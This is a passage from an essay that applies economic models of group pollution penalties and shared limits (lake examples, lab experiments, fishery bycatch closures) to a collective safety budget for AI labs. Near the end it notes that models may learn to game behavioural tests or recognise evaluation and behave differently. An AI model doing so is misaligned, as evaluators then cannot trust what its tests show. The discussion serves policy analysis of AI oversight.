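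Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, object that a retroactive tax loses much of a voluntary scheme's political appeal and would be hard to collect if firms had entered and left the industry in the meantime. They propose lowering the cutoff instead, by an amount that depends on how far the group exceeded the ceiling. On the lake, suppose the tax lasts three years and the cutoff falls by a third of a unit for each excess unit. If all five firms emit 9, the cutoff drops from 25 to about 18.3 and each firm pays about 26.7 a year, or 80 over the three years. That equals the retroactive bill, apart from interest, but the firms pay it on future pollution.

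### When some firms do all the cutting

Free riding can be more extreme when a regulator threatens a whole industry. In a 2008 paper that Segerson summarises, Dawson and Segerson studied a threat to regulate an industry unless it cuts its total emissions. They found equilibria in which some firms cut emissions enough to avert the regulation while the rest do nothing.

Suppose regulation would cost each firm on the lake 23. Two firms emit 9 each and the other three share the remaining 7 units, about 2.3 each. The two free riders earn 24.5 each, while the other three lose 4.4 each. If one of those three stopped cutting and emitted 9, regulation would follow and it would lose 5.2 instead of 4.4, so it keeps cutting. The scheme doesn't determine which firms free ride, and each would gain by convincing the others early on that it won't cut.

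The industry as a whole meets its target, so a regulator that watches only the total would see a success. The regulator may be right, since a lopsided voluntary effort can, as Segerson and Wu point out, cost society less than the threatened policy if that policy is inefficient or expensive to design.

### What players did in the laboratory

Theory identifies the equilibria but doesn't predict which one people will reach, so economists turned to experiments. In a typical experiment, each player acts as a firm, chooses how much to emit, and earns money according to a payoff table. The group then learns its total emissions and pays whatever the scheme requires.

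Early results for fixed penalties were discouraging. Nalbantian and Schotter tested them on work teams in 1997 and concluded that groups needed either costly monitoring or competition between teams. In *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards* (2002), Spraggon adapted their experiment to compare four of Segerson's schemes. Those with fixed payments had several equilibria, while those with proportional payments had only one. Spraggon found that a well-designed scheme could bring a group to its target without monitoring, even when the outcome was partly random.

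Individual players complied less consistently, however, and some who had made the right choice themselves still paid large fines. The group-level fit was also looser than it sounds. Suter and colleagues report that players in Spraggon's experiment emitted 31.84 units on average under a proportional tax, when 25 was best. Spraggon (1999), a doctoral thesis on the same schemes, attributes the departures from equilibrium to a preference for equal outcomes and to mistakes.

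Most later work also favours the proportional penalty. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, ran an experiment that resembles the lake especially closely, because the polluters suffered from their own pollution. They compared four schemes against no regulation. A tax on the group's total and a tax on each player's inputs were both "very efficient and reliable", while a fixed group fine was only "fairly" so. A tax combined with a subsidy for pollution below the target left the players and society worse off than no regulation. On the lake, this kind of scheme would pay all five firms to shut down together.

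In the coffee-mill experiment that Alpízar and colleagues ran with pairs of players, the collective fine had a second, worse equilibrium. If each player removed only one unit of pollution instead of two, both paid the fine, and neither could do better by changing alone. Each earned 47 points instead of 74. No more than 24 per cent of pairs ended up there in any round, but with only two players this equilibrium is easy to escape. Most of the failures came from pairs in which the players made different choices.

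Suter and colleagues tested the threatened tax at Cornell University, with 138 participants in groups of six. Without regulation, each player earned the most by emitting 20 units, for a group total of 120. The group ceiling was 72, or 12 each. In two treatments, players faced a proportional tax from the start. In the other four, they paid nothing until the group exceeded 72, which triggered three rounds of tax. Four groups played each treatment for 18 rounds. Efficiency is a group's gain over unrestrained pollution, as a share of the largest possible gain, assuming every unit does the same damage.

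| Treatment | Average number of rounds in which groups met the ceiling voluntarily | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from the start, counted from 72 | – | 81.5% |
| Tax from the start, counted from 50 | – | 64.3% |
| Threatened tax, counted from 66 | 1.5 | 79.9% |
| Threatened tax, counted from 50 | 5.75 | 75.4% |
| Threatened tax, cutoff falls with the excess | 3.5 | 82.4% |
| Threatened tax, counted from 50, players could talk | 17 | 98.3% |

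Groups that couldn't talk rarely met the ceiling voluntarily, but the averages hide an all-or-nothing pattern. With the cutoff at 50, one group succeeded in all 18 rounds, another in five and two in none. With the falling cutoff, which in theory removes the equilibrium in which nobody cuts, one group succeeded in 14 rounds and three never did. Each version had only four groups, so the differences between the three versions without talk could easily be due to chance.

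A small share of defectors can spoil the result for most groups. In the first round, about 80 per cent of the players in those three versions emitted 12 units or fewer, so the threat worked on most of them. But if each of six players independently has an 80 per cent chance of complying, all six comply only about a quarter of the time. With the cutoff at 66, average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units in the first half to 17.3 in the second, as players learned that others weren't holding back. Suter and colleagues suspect that most of the early defectors had misunderstood the payoffs, because about as many players made the same mistake in a side test where only their own emissions counted.

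The efficiency figures depend on how the damage grows. When the researchers assumed that harm stays flat up to 72 units and then climbs twice as steeply, the ordinary tax counted from 72 was only 54.1 per cent efficient, while the groups that could talk were still 95.4 per cent efficient. If AI risk has such a threshold, coming close to the ceiling on average would be worth much less than the first figures suggest.

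### Groups that could talk

The players in the last treatment could talk for up to five minutes before rounds 6, 11, 16 and 21. They couldn't make threats or promise side payments, and nothing they agreed was binding. Even so, they exceeded the ceiling only once, when a player typed the wrong number. The whole group then paid the tax for three rounds.

Talk works so well here because the players want the same equilibrium. Agreeing to emit 12 gives each player reason to expect that the others will do so, and the penalty makes emitting 12 the best choice for a player who expects this. A fixed penalty creates a similar need for reassurance, and Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006) found in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* that communication made schemes with fixed fines more efficient.

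Under other designs, talking helps players collude against the scheme. If the regulator on the lake charged 4 per unit above 20 instead of above 25, each firm acting alone would still emit 5 and owe 20 a year. By agreeing to emit 4 each, the firms could avoid the whole bill and raise their payoffs from −7.5 to 12. But they would give up more in production than the cleaner water was worth. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) observed this kind of collusion in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*. Players who could talk emitted well below the best level, while those who couldn't came close to it.

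Counting the tax from 25 removes this reason to collude. But Segerson notes that the reason returns under a fixed fine when chance affects the total. The firms may then agree to cut pollution by too much to reduce the risk of being fined. Some extra caution may be welcome if the aim is to limit a danger to outsiders, but it still costs the firms money and makes the agreement harder to keep.

### From students to large companies

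Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. The Cornell players earned about 20 dollars on average for an hour's work. In the coffee-mill experiment, a round in which both players made the efficient choice was worth about 6 dollars to a manager and 60 cents to a student. A large company would have far more at stake and would employ people to work out its best response.

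The experiment with managers suggests how experience and higher stakes might change the results. Under the collective fine, which both groups played first, pairs of managers missed the target in 35 per cent of rounds and pairs of students in 50 per cent. Under the random fine, every manager who had to pay removed more pollution in the remaining rounds. Only about half of the fined students removed more in the next round, and many of them soon went back to removing less. Alpízar and colleagues suggest that the managers may have disliked risk more or learned faster. Their sample was 32 people from one industry, so the comparison is only weak evidence that companies might do better than students.

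Companies may also make fewer of the students' errors. In a separate analysis of individual decisions, Spraggon (2002) found that two-thirds of subjects behaved consistently with maximising their own payoff, 28 per cent seemed to pursue some other goal, and 6 per cent chose at random. A board of directors is unlikely to choose at random. But better calculation doesn't prevent pollution under a fixed penalty when every company expects the others to pollute, because polluting then gives each company its highest payoff.

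Group size is less of a concern, because the experiments used pairs and groups of six, and there are about that many leading AI labs. The results on coordination are therefore more relevant to the labs than to a valley with hundreds of farms. What the players knew is less realistic. At Cornell, all six players had identical costs and a sheet listing the earnings from every level of emissions, whereas competing companies have different costs and tend to keep them secret. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, Spraggon (2003) found that groups of unequal players could also reach a target, but with substantial inefficiency.

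Field studies have covered farmers, gold miners and forest users, but Segerson notes that most tested shared rewards rather than shared penalties. Groups found it hard to coordinate to earn fixed rewards, as theory predicts, and did better with strong leadership and open communication. Coordination may be somewhat easier under penalties, because some experiments suggest that people coordinate better to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

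The closest parallel to a few large companies under a shared limit is an industry that faces a collective threat of regulation. Segerson expects less coordination in such an industry than in a village or a fishing cooperative, unless a strong trade association can monitor its members and punish those that fall short. Studies of these industries have found free riding, as Dawson and Segerson's model predicts, but in some cases the threat worked.

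## Dividing the ceiling among those who share it

The five firms on the lake can divide their ceiling of 25 units in many ways. The penalties described so far leave that choice to the firms, unless the regulator sets a proportional penalty at exactly the right rate. A regulator that wants a particular division can charge the firms different rates or give each firm a share of the ceiling. If it does neither, the firms may race to use up the ceiling before their neighbours do.

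### Weights and the multiplier

In 1965 the mathematician J. B. Rosen studied games in which one limit applies to the sum of all the players' choices. A shared-constraint equilibrium of such a game is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing its own choice within the limit. If the firms treat the ceiling as law, any division of the full 25 units that gives no firm more than 9 is an equilibrium of this kind. For example, if one firm emits 9 and the others 4 each, the four would like to emit more but have no room, and the fifth does not want to.

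Rosen chose among these outcomes with the help of the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much a firm would gain from one more unit of room under the ceiling. An extra unit earns a firm 10 − e in profit and costs it 1 through dirtier water, so its multiplier is 9 − e. Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth...*, explain the rule. The regulator gives each firm a weight, r, and looks for the equilibrium in which every firm's multiplier equals a common number, λ, divided by that firm's weight:

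9 − e = λ/r

If all the weights are 1, each firm emits 9 − λ and the total is 45 − 5λ. Setting the total equal to 25 gives λ = 4, the same as the rate of the proportional penalty. If the regulator doubles one firm's weight, that firm emits 9 − λ/2, the total becomes 45 − 4.5λ, and λ rises to about 4.44.

| | Weight | Multiplier (λ/r) | Emissions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, equal weights | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12.5 |
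| Favoured firm | 2 | 2.22 | 6.78 | 19.8 |
| Each of the other four | 1 | 4.44 | 4.56 | 10.2 |

A double weight therefore gives the favoured firm only about 1.5 times as much as each of the others. It also lowers the group's earnings from 62.5 to 60.5, because the favoured firm earns only 3.22 in profit from its last unit, while another firm could have earned 5.44 from it.

The method is useful only if each set of weights leads to a single equilibrium. Rosen proved that it does when the game has a property called diagonal strict concavity. Take any two different patterns of emissions, and let g and g′ be what a firm would gain from one more unit of its own emissions under each pattern. The property holds if the sum over all firms of

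r(e − e′)(g′ − g)

is always positive. Roughly, a firm's gain from polluting more must fall as it pollutes more, and this effect must outweigh the influence that firms have on one another's gains. On the lake g is 9 − e, so each term is r(e − e′)², which is positive whenever a firm's emissions differ between the two patterns. Every set of positive weights therefore picks out exactly one division.

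The regulator can turn the multiplier into a penalty rate by charging each firm λ/r for every unit by which the total exceeds the ceiling. The favoured firm would face a rate of 2.22 and the others 4.44. Acting in its own interest, each firm then chooses the emissions intended for it, and no firm pays while the total stays at 25. Krawczyk (2005), in *Coupled constraint Nash equilibria in environmental games*, solved a model of polluters in a river basin in this way, and the solution contains the information a legislator would need to choose such charges.

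The charge depends only on the total, so a regulator can in principle steer the division by setting different rates for different firms, without measuring any individual firm's pollution. A single rate of 4.44 for all five, like any common rate above 4, would leave the division open. But to calculate the right set of rates, the regulator has to know every firm's profits. And if the firms didn't respond as predicted, the regulator couldn't tell from a reading of 25 in the lake which of them had taken the larger share.

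### When equal weights are best

Equal weights don't always give firms equal shares. Suppose one of the five firms is more profitable, so that its first unit of emissions earns 14 instead of 10. With equal weights, λ is 4.8, the more profitable firm emits 8.2 and the others emit 4.2 each. This division of the 25 units also earns the group the most, because the last unit adds 5.8 to each firm's profit, so moving units between firms would gain nothing.

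Boucekkine and colleagues found that equilibrium and efficiency also coincide for two regions that share an energy limit but don't otherwise affect each other. In *An environmental game with coupling constraints*, Tidball and Zaccour (2005) compared players who act separately, cooperate fully, or only pool their environmental limits, and showed that pooling the limits can produce the same outcome as full cooperation.

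The match can fail when the players also help one another. Boucekkine and colleagues modelled Belgium, with Flanders and Wallonia sharing a limit on energy use, which stands in for emissions. Around 2000, Flanders used 61 per cent of the country's energy and produced 57 per cent of its output, while Wallonia used 33 per cent and produced 24 per cent. Although Flanders produced more with each unit of energy, national revenue in the model rose when the regulator shifted the burden onto Flanders and let Wallonia use more energy. Both regions gained, because Flanders relied on Wallonia's industry more than Wallonia relied on Flanders.

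That result depends on the strength of the spillovers, which nobody measured directly. Boucekkine and colleagues fitted it to data from a single year and do not claim that theirs is the only fit. When they assumed that Flanders relied much less on Wallonia, favouring Wallonia no longer raised revenue consistently. They concluded that there is "no simple theorem" for sharing such a burden efficiently.

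Krawczyk and Tidball (2016) found in *Economic Problems With Constraints* that a shared-constraint equilibrium can't fully match the efficient outcome if the players' activities both harm and benefit others at the same time. A regulator can still use weights to keep the total under the ceiling in that case, but it can't count on finding weights that also give the best division.

### The race to use up an undivided ceiling

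Suppose the regulator leaves the 25 units undivided. It lets the firms emit as they like until the year's total reaches 25, then closes all five until the new year. Segerson treats such a closure as a fixed group penalty, because every firm loses the profit it would have made in the remaining months.

If each of the five firms emits at a rate of 5 a year, the allowance lasts until December and each firm earns 12.5. If one firm speeds up to 9, the allowance runs out about 50 days early. The faster pace would add 12 to that firm's earnings over a full year, and the lost days subtract only 6.8, so it earns 17.7. The other four lose the same 50 days and earn 7.3 each. If all five run at 9, the regulator closes them in late July and each earns 2.5. A firm that then slowed to 5 on its own would do even worse, at −2.1.

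So the undivided ceiling protects the lake, but each firm earns less than the 4.5 it earned with no limit. A fixed penalty of 10 would have deterred the first defector, but the closure doesn't, because the defector's loss depends on how many days remain when it starts, and by then the defector has already used more than a fifth of the allowance.

Fishing fleets often work under rules like this. Crews catch some fish and other animals they don't want, called bycatch, and many regulators close a fishery to everyone once the fleet's total bycatch reaches a limit. Abbott and Wilen (2006), in *Strategic Joint Production Under Common-Pool Output Quotas*, modelled such a fleet. In their model, the season ends when the fleet reaches its limit on either target fish or bycatch. Crews can avoid bycatch by fishing more slowly and carefully. The fleet would do best to fish slowly enough for the season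 to run its full length, but each crew considers only its own losses from an early closure.

Abbott and Wilen chose numbers to favour restraint. Discarding bycatch was expensive, and boats could work at up to 80 per cent of capacity without catching bycatch faster than the limits allowed. Even so, with five boats the bycatch limit ended the season before the fleet had caught its quota of target fish. With twelve, every boat fished at full capacity. Only a single boat fishing alone behaved in the way that was best for the fleet.

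When Abbott and Wilen gave the boats gear that caught less bycatch, the crews had less reason to be careful, so they fished harder and the season usually became shorter. In the published version, *Regulation of fisheries bycatch with common-pool output quotas* (2009), they again found short seasons and uncaught target fish, even with very clean gear.

### Seventeen turtles

Hawaii's swordfish fleet worked for years under limits that were not divided among its boats. According to Environment Hawaii's *Swordfish Fishery Is Shut Down After Reaching Limit on Loggerhead Takes*, a federal judge closed most of the fishery in 1999 after conservation groups sued to protect sea turtles. It reopened in May 2004 with an observer on every boat and fleet-wide yearly limits of 16 leatherback and 17 loggerhead turtles.

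In 2005 the boats caught 12 loggerheads and fished all year. In 2006 they reached 17, and the federal fisheries service closed the fishery from 20 March until the end of December (NMFS, 2006). By then the fleet had used only 40 per cent of the certificates that entitled it to set its lines (Western Pacific Fishery Management Council, *Pelagics FMP Reg Amendment 6 Turtle Caps*, 2019). The rules originally required a seven-day wait before a closure, but officials removed it by emergency order because the fleet could have passed the limit in that time.

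This looks like a race, and *Analyses of Observer Data for the Hawaii-Based Longline Swordfish Fishery* (Gilman, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2006) partly supports that reading. The fleet fished 48 per cent more in the first quarter of 2006 than a year earlier, while the number of loggerheads caught for a given amount of fishing didn't change significantly. But swordfish are easiest to catch in the first quarter, so crews had a good reason to go out early even without a limit. The figures show that more fishing used up the allowance, but they don't show that fear of a closure caused the extra fishing.

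The closure punished careful and careless crews alike. Of the 68 boats that had fished for swordfish since observers came aboard, two caught 17 per cent of all the turtles and fifteen caught none. Dividing the limit equally wouldn't have been practical, since 17 loggerheads among 68 boats is a quarter of a turtle each. Crews caught no turtles in 95 per cent of observed sets, so one unlucky haul could have put a careful crew over its share.

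Members of a group can insure one another against such bad luck by pooling their shares. But Segerson cautions that a group can be more likely to exceed its joint limit than a single member is to exceed its own, depending on the limits and on how chance affects each member.

The Hawaiian fleet reached its limit of 17 loggerheads again in 2019, and NMFS's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Closure of the 2019 Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery* (2019) announced a closure from 19 March, almost the same date as before. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) then removed the fleet's loggerhead limit and lowered its leatherback limit from 26 back to 16. It also limited each boat to five loggerheads and two leatherbacks per trip. A boat that reaches either number must stop fishing and return to port, and it faces further restrictions if it reaches a limit twice in a year.

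The fleet now has a limit on the total number of leatherbacks caught and a limit for each boat per trip. For loggerheads, trip limits replaced the fleet-wide limit, so more trips can mean more turtles caught. The fisheries service accepted this because it judged that the loggerhead population didn't currently need a fleet-wide limit. A regulator that feared a catastrophe would find it harder to give up a limit on the total.

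### What changed when Alaskan trawlers got their own shares

The best evidence on dividing a limit comes from a trawler fleet in the Bering Sea, off Alaska. The trawlers fish for sole, cod and other species that live near the seabed, and their main unwanted catch is halibut. Until 2008 the vessels shared the fleet's limits. Abbott, Wilen and Reimer show in *Technology or Incentives?* that in 2006 the yellowfin sole fishery closed on 20 April, 8 June and 8 August, reopening briefly in between. The usual cause of closures in these fisheries was the limit on halibut and similar bycatch.

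In 2008 each vessel received a share of the target fish based on its past catch. Owners could put their shares into a cooperative, which also held a bycatch allowance, or into a common pool. Seven companies with 16 vessels formed the first cooperative. *Hidden Flexibility* (Abbott, Haynie and Reimer, 2015) compared catches before and after the change and found a substantial shift away from bycatch and towards valuable fish.

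The crews achieved this without new technology. According to the three researchers' summary for NOAA Fisheries, vessels moved away from areas rich in halibut, changed position after a haul with a lot of halibut, and fished less at night. They could have done all this before 2008, but a crew that took the trouble would have left more of the halibut limit for everyone else.

The study compares one fleet before and after a reform that divided the limit, made each vessel accountable for its own catch, and gave the shares to a few companies that could make and enforce agreements. The study can't separate the effects of these changes, but it is strong evidence against the view that the fleet could not have caught less halibut.

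### Tradable shares backed by a group penalty

If firms can sell their shares, the regulator doesn't have to find the best division itself. Suppose each of the five firms receives permits for 5 units. The more profitable firm, whose first unit earns 14, would buy permits for 0.8 units from each of the others at 5.8 per unit. It would then emit 8.2 and the others 4.2 each, the same efficient division that equal weights produced. In a competitive market the firms would reach this division whoever held the permits at the start, so the first allocation affects only who pays whom. With only five traders, though, one large buyer might push the price down.

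Permits normally require the regulator to measure each firm's pollution, since a firm could otherwise sell its permits and go on polluting. *Tradable permits under threat to manage nonpoint source pollution* (Ali, Le Grusse and Rio, 2008) proposes a group penalty to prevent this. The regulator hands out permits that add up to the ceiling and announces that if total pollution exceeds the ceiling, every firm will pay a tax on each unit of the excess. It sets the first year's tax rate higher than any firm's cost of cutting a unit, so that no firm gains by cheating. The firms trade permits, and if total pollution stays within the ceiling, the regulator uses the permit price as the next year's tax rate.

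In the example, a firm that sold its last permit and emitted the unit anyway would earn 5.8 from production and pay 5.8 in tax. It would lose money by cheating on a larger scale. The permits also determine how much each firm emits, which the penalty alone does not always do. The regulator can use the permit price to estimate the firms' costs, instead of paying for that information or guessing.

The proposal is a short theoretical paper and reports no experiment with paid participants. It assumes a competitive market and firms that trust one another to stay within their permits. If one firm exceeds its permits by mistake, the other four also pay the tax, even though they hold permits for everything they emitted.

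If a regulator can measure each polluter's pollution, permit trading can work without the group penalty. *Cap and trade bycatch management with costly avoidance* (Singh and Weninger, 2014) models fishing boats that can partly avoid bycatch by giving up some of their target catch. Under tradable permits, a crew that avoids bycatch has permits left to sell, but under a fleet-wide limit it gains nothing by doing so.

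### Shares for labs of unequal size

AI labs differ from one another more than the five firms do, so the basis for dividing a safety budget would matter a great deal to them. Past computing power is the easiest basis to apply. The AI Futures Project has suggested that each company keep about 5 per cent of its computing power for making models more capable. This would be a division by computing power, because a company with ten times as much could do ten times as much of this research. The largest labs would lose least, so they might accept it. A new lab would get almost nothing unless it could buy a share.

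Labs that expected such a rule would also have a reason to grow faster before it took effect. Suppose the firms on the lake learn that the regulator will divide permits in proportion to this year's emissions. A firm that raises its emissions from 9 to 10 while the others stay at 9 loses 0.5 this year, but it receives 5.43 permits instead of 5 in every later year. At a permit price of 5, the extra 0.43 is worth about 2.2 a year. A regulator can prevent this by basing the division on a year that is already over, as long as the labs didn't expect the rule.

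Dividing the ceiling by revenue has a better economic justification, since an efficient division gives the largest allowance to whoever can earn the most with it. But a lab's total revenue doesn't measure what it would gain from taking a little more risk. A company that earns billions from older, safer models would receive a large allowance that it might use on something far more dangerous. Dividing by revenue would give labs another reason to rush products to market.

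If shares depended on safety records, labs would gain by being careful before the division. But serious accidents are rare. A Hawaiian boat with no turtles on its record may have had a skilful crew, been lucky, or fished very little. Since no lab has caused a catastrophe, the regulator would have to judge labs on smaller incidents, many of which outsiders learn about only from the labs themselves. A lab that lost part of its share for every incident would have a reason not to report them. The Hawaiian limits avoid this problem because every boat carries an observer.

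None of these measures reflects how labs benefit one another. A small lab that publishes methods for controlling AI may reduce the risk from all its rivals, even as its own models add to the total. Krawczyk and Tidball found that equilibrium and efficiency can't fully match when there is this mixture of harm and benefit. As with Wallonia, the best division might favour a lab that looks inefficient when judged alone.

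Leaving the budget undivided would avoid the argument over shares but would reward the labs that took risks first. Suppose a government limited the risk that all labs together could create in a year, and halted dangerous training runs once they reached the limit. A lab that started its riskiest run in January would finish with a new model, while a lab that spent the spring improving its safeguards might find in June that no budget remained. Both would have to stop dangerous training for the rest of the year, but only the first would have a new model to sell, and the halt would protect its lead over its rivals.

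The race would also waste part of the budget. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the level of capability that is safe rises as research on control advances, so a step that is dangerous this year may be harmless next year. Labs rushing to use a shared budget would take each step early, when it carries the most risk, so the same budget would allow less progress. Safer training methods might not help much if labs responded as the fishing boats in Abbott and Wilen's model did to cleaner gear. Even with only five boats, the season in that model closed early, and there are about as many leading AI labs.

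## Measuring the total in pollution and in AI

A penalty on the whole group can only be as good as the measurement of the group's total. So far we have assumed that the regulator measures the lake's pollution perfectly, so a total of 25 always reads as 25. In practice, samples vary with the weather and the sampling location, and there is no established way to measure the total risk from AI.

### What a five-unit error does to a fixed penalty

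Suppose the reading can be off by up to 5 units in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the firms emit 25 units, the reading falls between 20 and 30. Set the trigger at 25, so that every firm owes the fixed penalty if the reading is above 25.

One more unit of emissions now raises the chance of a penalty by only ten percentage points. That unit is worth 4 to a firm, so the penalty has to be 40 to discourage it, compared with 8 when the reading was perfect. Even when all firms comply and the total is exactly 25, half of all readings come out above the trigger, so each firm pays an average of 20 a year, more than its payoff of 12.5. Doubling the error to 10 units doubles both the required penalty and the average payment.

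The regulator can avoid this by raising the trigger to 30. No reading can exceed 30 while the true total is 25, so compliant firms never pay. A firm that adds a unit still raises the chance of a penalty by ten percentage points, so a penalty of 40 is still enough to deter it.

This works only if the regulator knows the largest possible error. Suppose errors can reach 10 units but the regulator believes they stop at 5. An extra unit then raises the chance of a penalty by five percentage points, for an expected cost of 2, so each firm expands to 7. The total rises to 35, and the firms pay the penalty in three years out of four.

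Many errors have no hard limit. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, about two-thirds of readings fall within 3 units of the truth, but a few fall far outside. The penalty that keeps the firms at 25 then depends on the trigger as follows:

| Trigger | Fixed penalty needed | Chance that compliant firms pay in a given year | Average yearly payment per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
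| 25 | 30 | 50% | 15.0 |
| 28 | 50 | 16% | 7.9 |
| 31 | 222 | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| 34 | 2,708 | 0.13% | 3.7 |

A higher trigger costs compliant firms less on average, but it relies on an enormous penalty that is almost never charged. A firm that earns 12.5 a year couldn't pay a penalty of 2,708. Millock and Salanié mention the extreme case, an infinite penalty with zero probability, which Mirrlees described in 1974. They add that such schemes depend on the precise distribution of the error, which a regulator rarely knows.

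A proportional penalty works better when readings contain errors. With an error of up to 5 units and a charge on readings above 25, an extra unit adds to the bill only half the time, so the rate has to rise from 4 to 8. Compliant firms pay 10 a year on average, half as much as under the fixed penalty. Segerson notes more generally that randomness changes the best rate when the charge starts at a baseline, but need not change it when firms also receive a subsidy for readings below the baseline. With the subsidy, a rate of 4 is still right and the errors cancel out over the years, but the firms have a reason to collude.

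Swings in the bill also hurt firms that dislike risk. Millock and Salanié point out that the lower rate for cooperative groups also reduces these swings. At a rate of 1 instead of 5, an error of 5 units changes the bill of each firm upstream of the town by 5 instead of 25.

### Random pollution and firms that disagree about it

Even when the total is measured perfectly, firms can be uncertain about the effect of their own conduct. Segerson's 1988 model allowed for this, and the 2022 review distinguishes two sources of chance. Weather may determine how much of a farmer's fertiliser reaches the stream, or conditions in the stream may determine how much harm a given load does. If each unit does more harm when the water is already dirty, and farmers can cut pollution in several ways, a single tax rate fixed in advance does not give the right incentives. The review's two remedies are a rate that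 varies with the harm an extra unit does under actual conditions, or a tax based on the total damage.

The firms may also disagree with the regulator about how pollution works. Cabe and Herriges (1992), in *The regulation of non-point-source pollution under imperfect and asymmetric information*, analysed a group tax in which each side has its own beliefs. A tax on the total influences a polluter only to the extent that the polluter thinks its emissions affect the measured total.

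Suppose the charge on the lake is 4 per unit and one firm believes that half of its discharge settles before reaching the sampling point. That firm acts as though the rate were 2 and emits 7. The other four stay at 5, so the total is 27 and every firm pays 8 a year because of one firm's belief. Charging that firm 8 per unit would bring it back to 5, but the regulator would have to know what it believes. AI labs disagree about much more than this. A lab convinced that its own models are safe would treat a charge on total risk as a cost that its conduct can't affect.

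The position of the instruments matters too. *Regulation of Heterogenous Non-Point Sources of Pollution Under Imperfect Information*, an earlier paper by Cabe and Herriges, considers a region in which pollution travels between zones. Measurement is expensive, so the regulator samples only some zones, and it has to choose them before it knows how the pollution behaves. If a current on the lake carries one firm's discharge away from the only sampling point, that firm will emit 9 units. The other four can then share all 25 units that the regulator measures, at 6.25 each, so the lake receives 34 in total.

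More sampling would help, but it uses money that could go to the clean-up. Farzin and Kaplan (1999), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Control Under Incomplete and Costly Information*, modelled a regulator that must divide a limited budget between collecting data and treating the pollution.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A group might know its total exactly but not the level at which disaster begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this uncertainty with students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing 1 euro each. Every chip contributed earned each group member 5 cents. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every player lost 15 euros.

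When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. When it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is known and the group is just reaching 150, a player who holds back an expensive chip saves 1 euro but loses 15. With the wide range, contributing that chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its owner. Every contributed chip also pays each player 5 cents, so the owner gets back 20 cents for the euro and the ten players together get back 2 euros. Uncertainty about the threshold's location therefore turned a coordination game into a prisoners' dilemma, in which the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses money.

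In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the experiment with narrower ranges and found a sharp dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. With the payoffs above, the dividing line should be a range of about 16 chips. Locating a threshold somewhat more precisely may therefore not help groups avoid disaster unless it brings the range below that line.

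A regulator's penalty can help by giving the players a known limit when they can't tell where the danger starts. But if the total is measured imprecisely, they again can't tell exactly when they will exceed the limit. And a regulator that doesn't know where the danger starts has to guess where to set the limit.

### Computing power and capability tests

Computing power is the easiest unit to add across labs. It is also visible early, because a lab has to run its chips for some time before it has a dangerous model. But outsiders can't readily check the amounts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish, and Anthropic offers outside evaluators access instead.

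A bigger problem is that the same amount of computing power produces more capable models each year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a figure METR considers very uncertain. If that is roughly right, a lab could stay within a fixed allowance of computing power and still become more dangerous at a faster rate each year, much as a factory could stay within a limit on the volume of its wastewater while the water became more toxic.

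Capability tests measure something closer to the danger. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But time horizons can't be added across labs, because five labs with ten-hour models aren't equivalent to one lab with a fifty-hour model.

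Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Tests work best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction also requires judgement, so a ceiling based on checkable tasks could miss the moment when models become able to run AI research themselves. Models could also reach the ceiling before they have that ability, if labs have trained them heavily on tasks like those in the tests.

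Tests also often come late. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is still using the model internally. Measurements that leave out unreleased models can also miss a trend. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with one sudden jump, but the pattern no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are included.

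Labs can distort the results without lying. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave well, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas sampling a lake does not change how much phosphorus is in it.

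### A trigger inside the margin of error

Anthropic's safety policy contains the kind of trigger a safety budget would need, and in 2026 the company's measurements were almost exactly at its threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI and not from extra computing power or other inputs.

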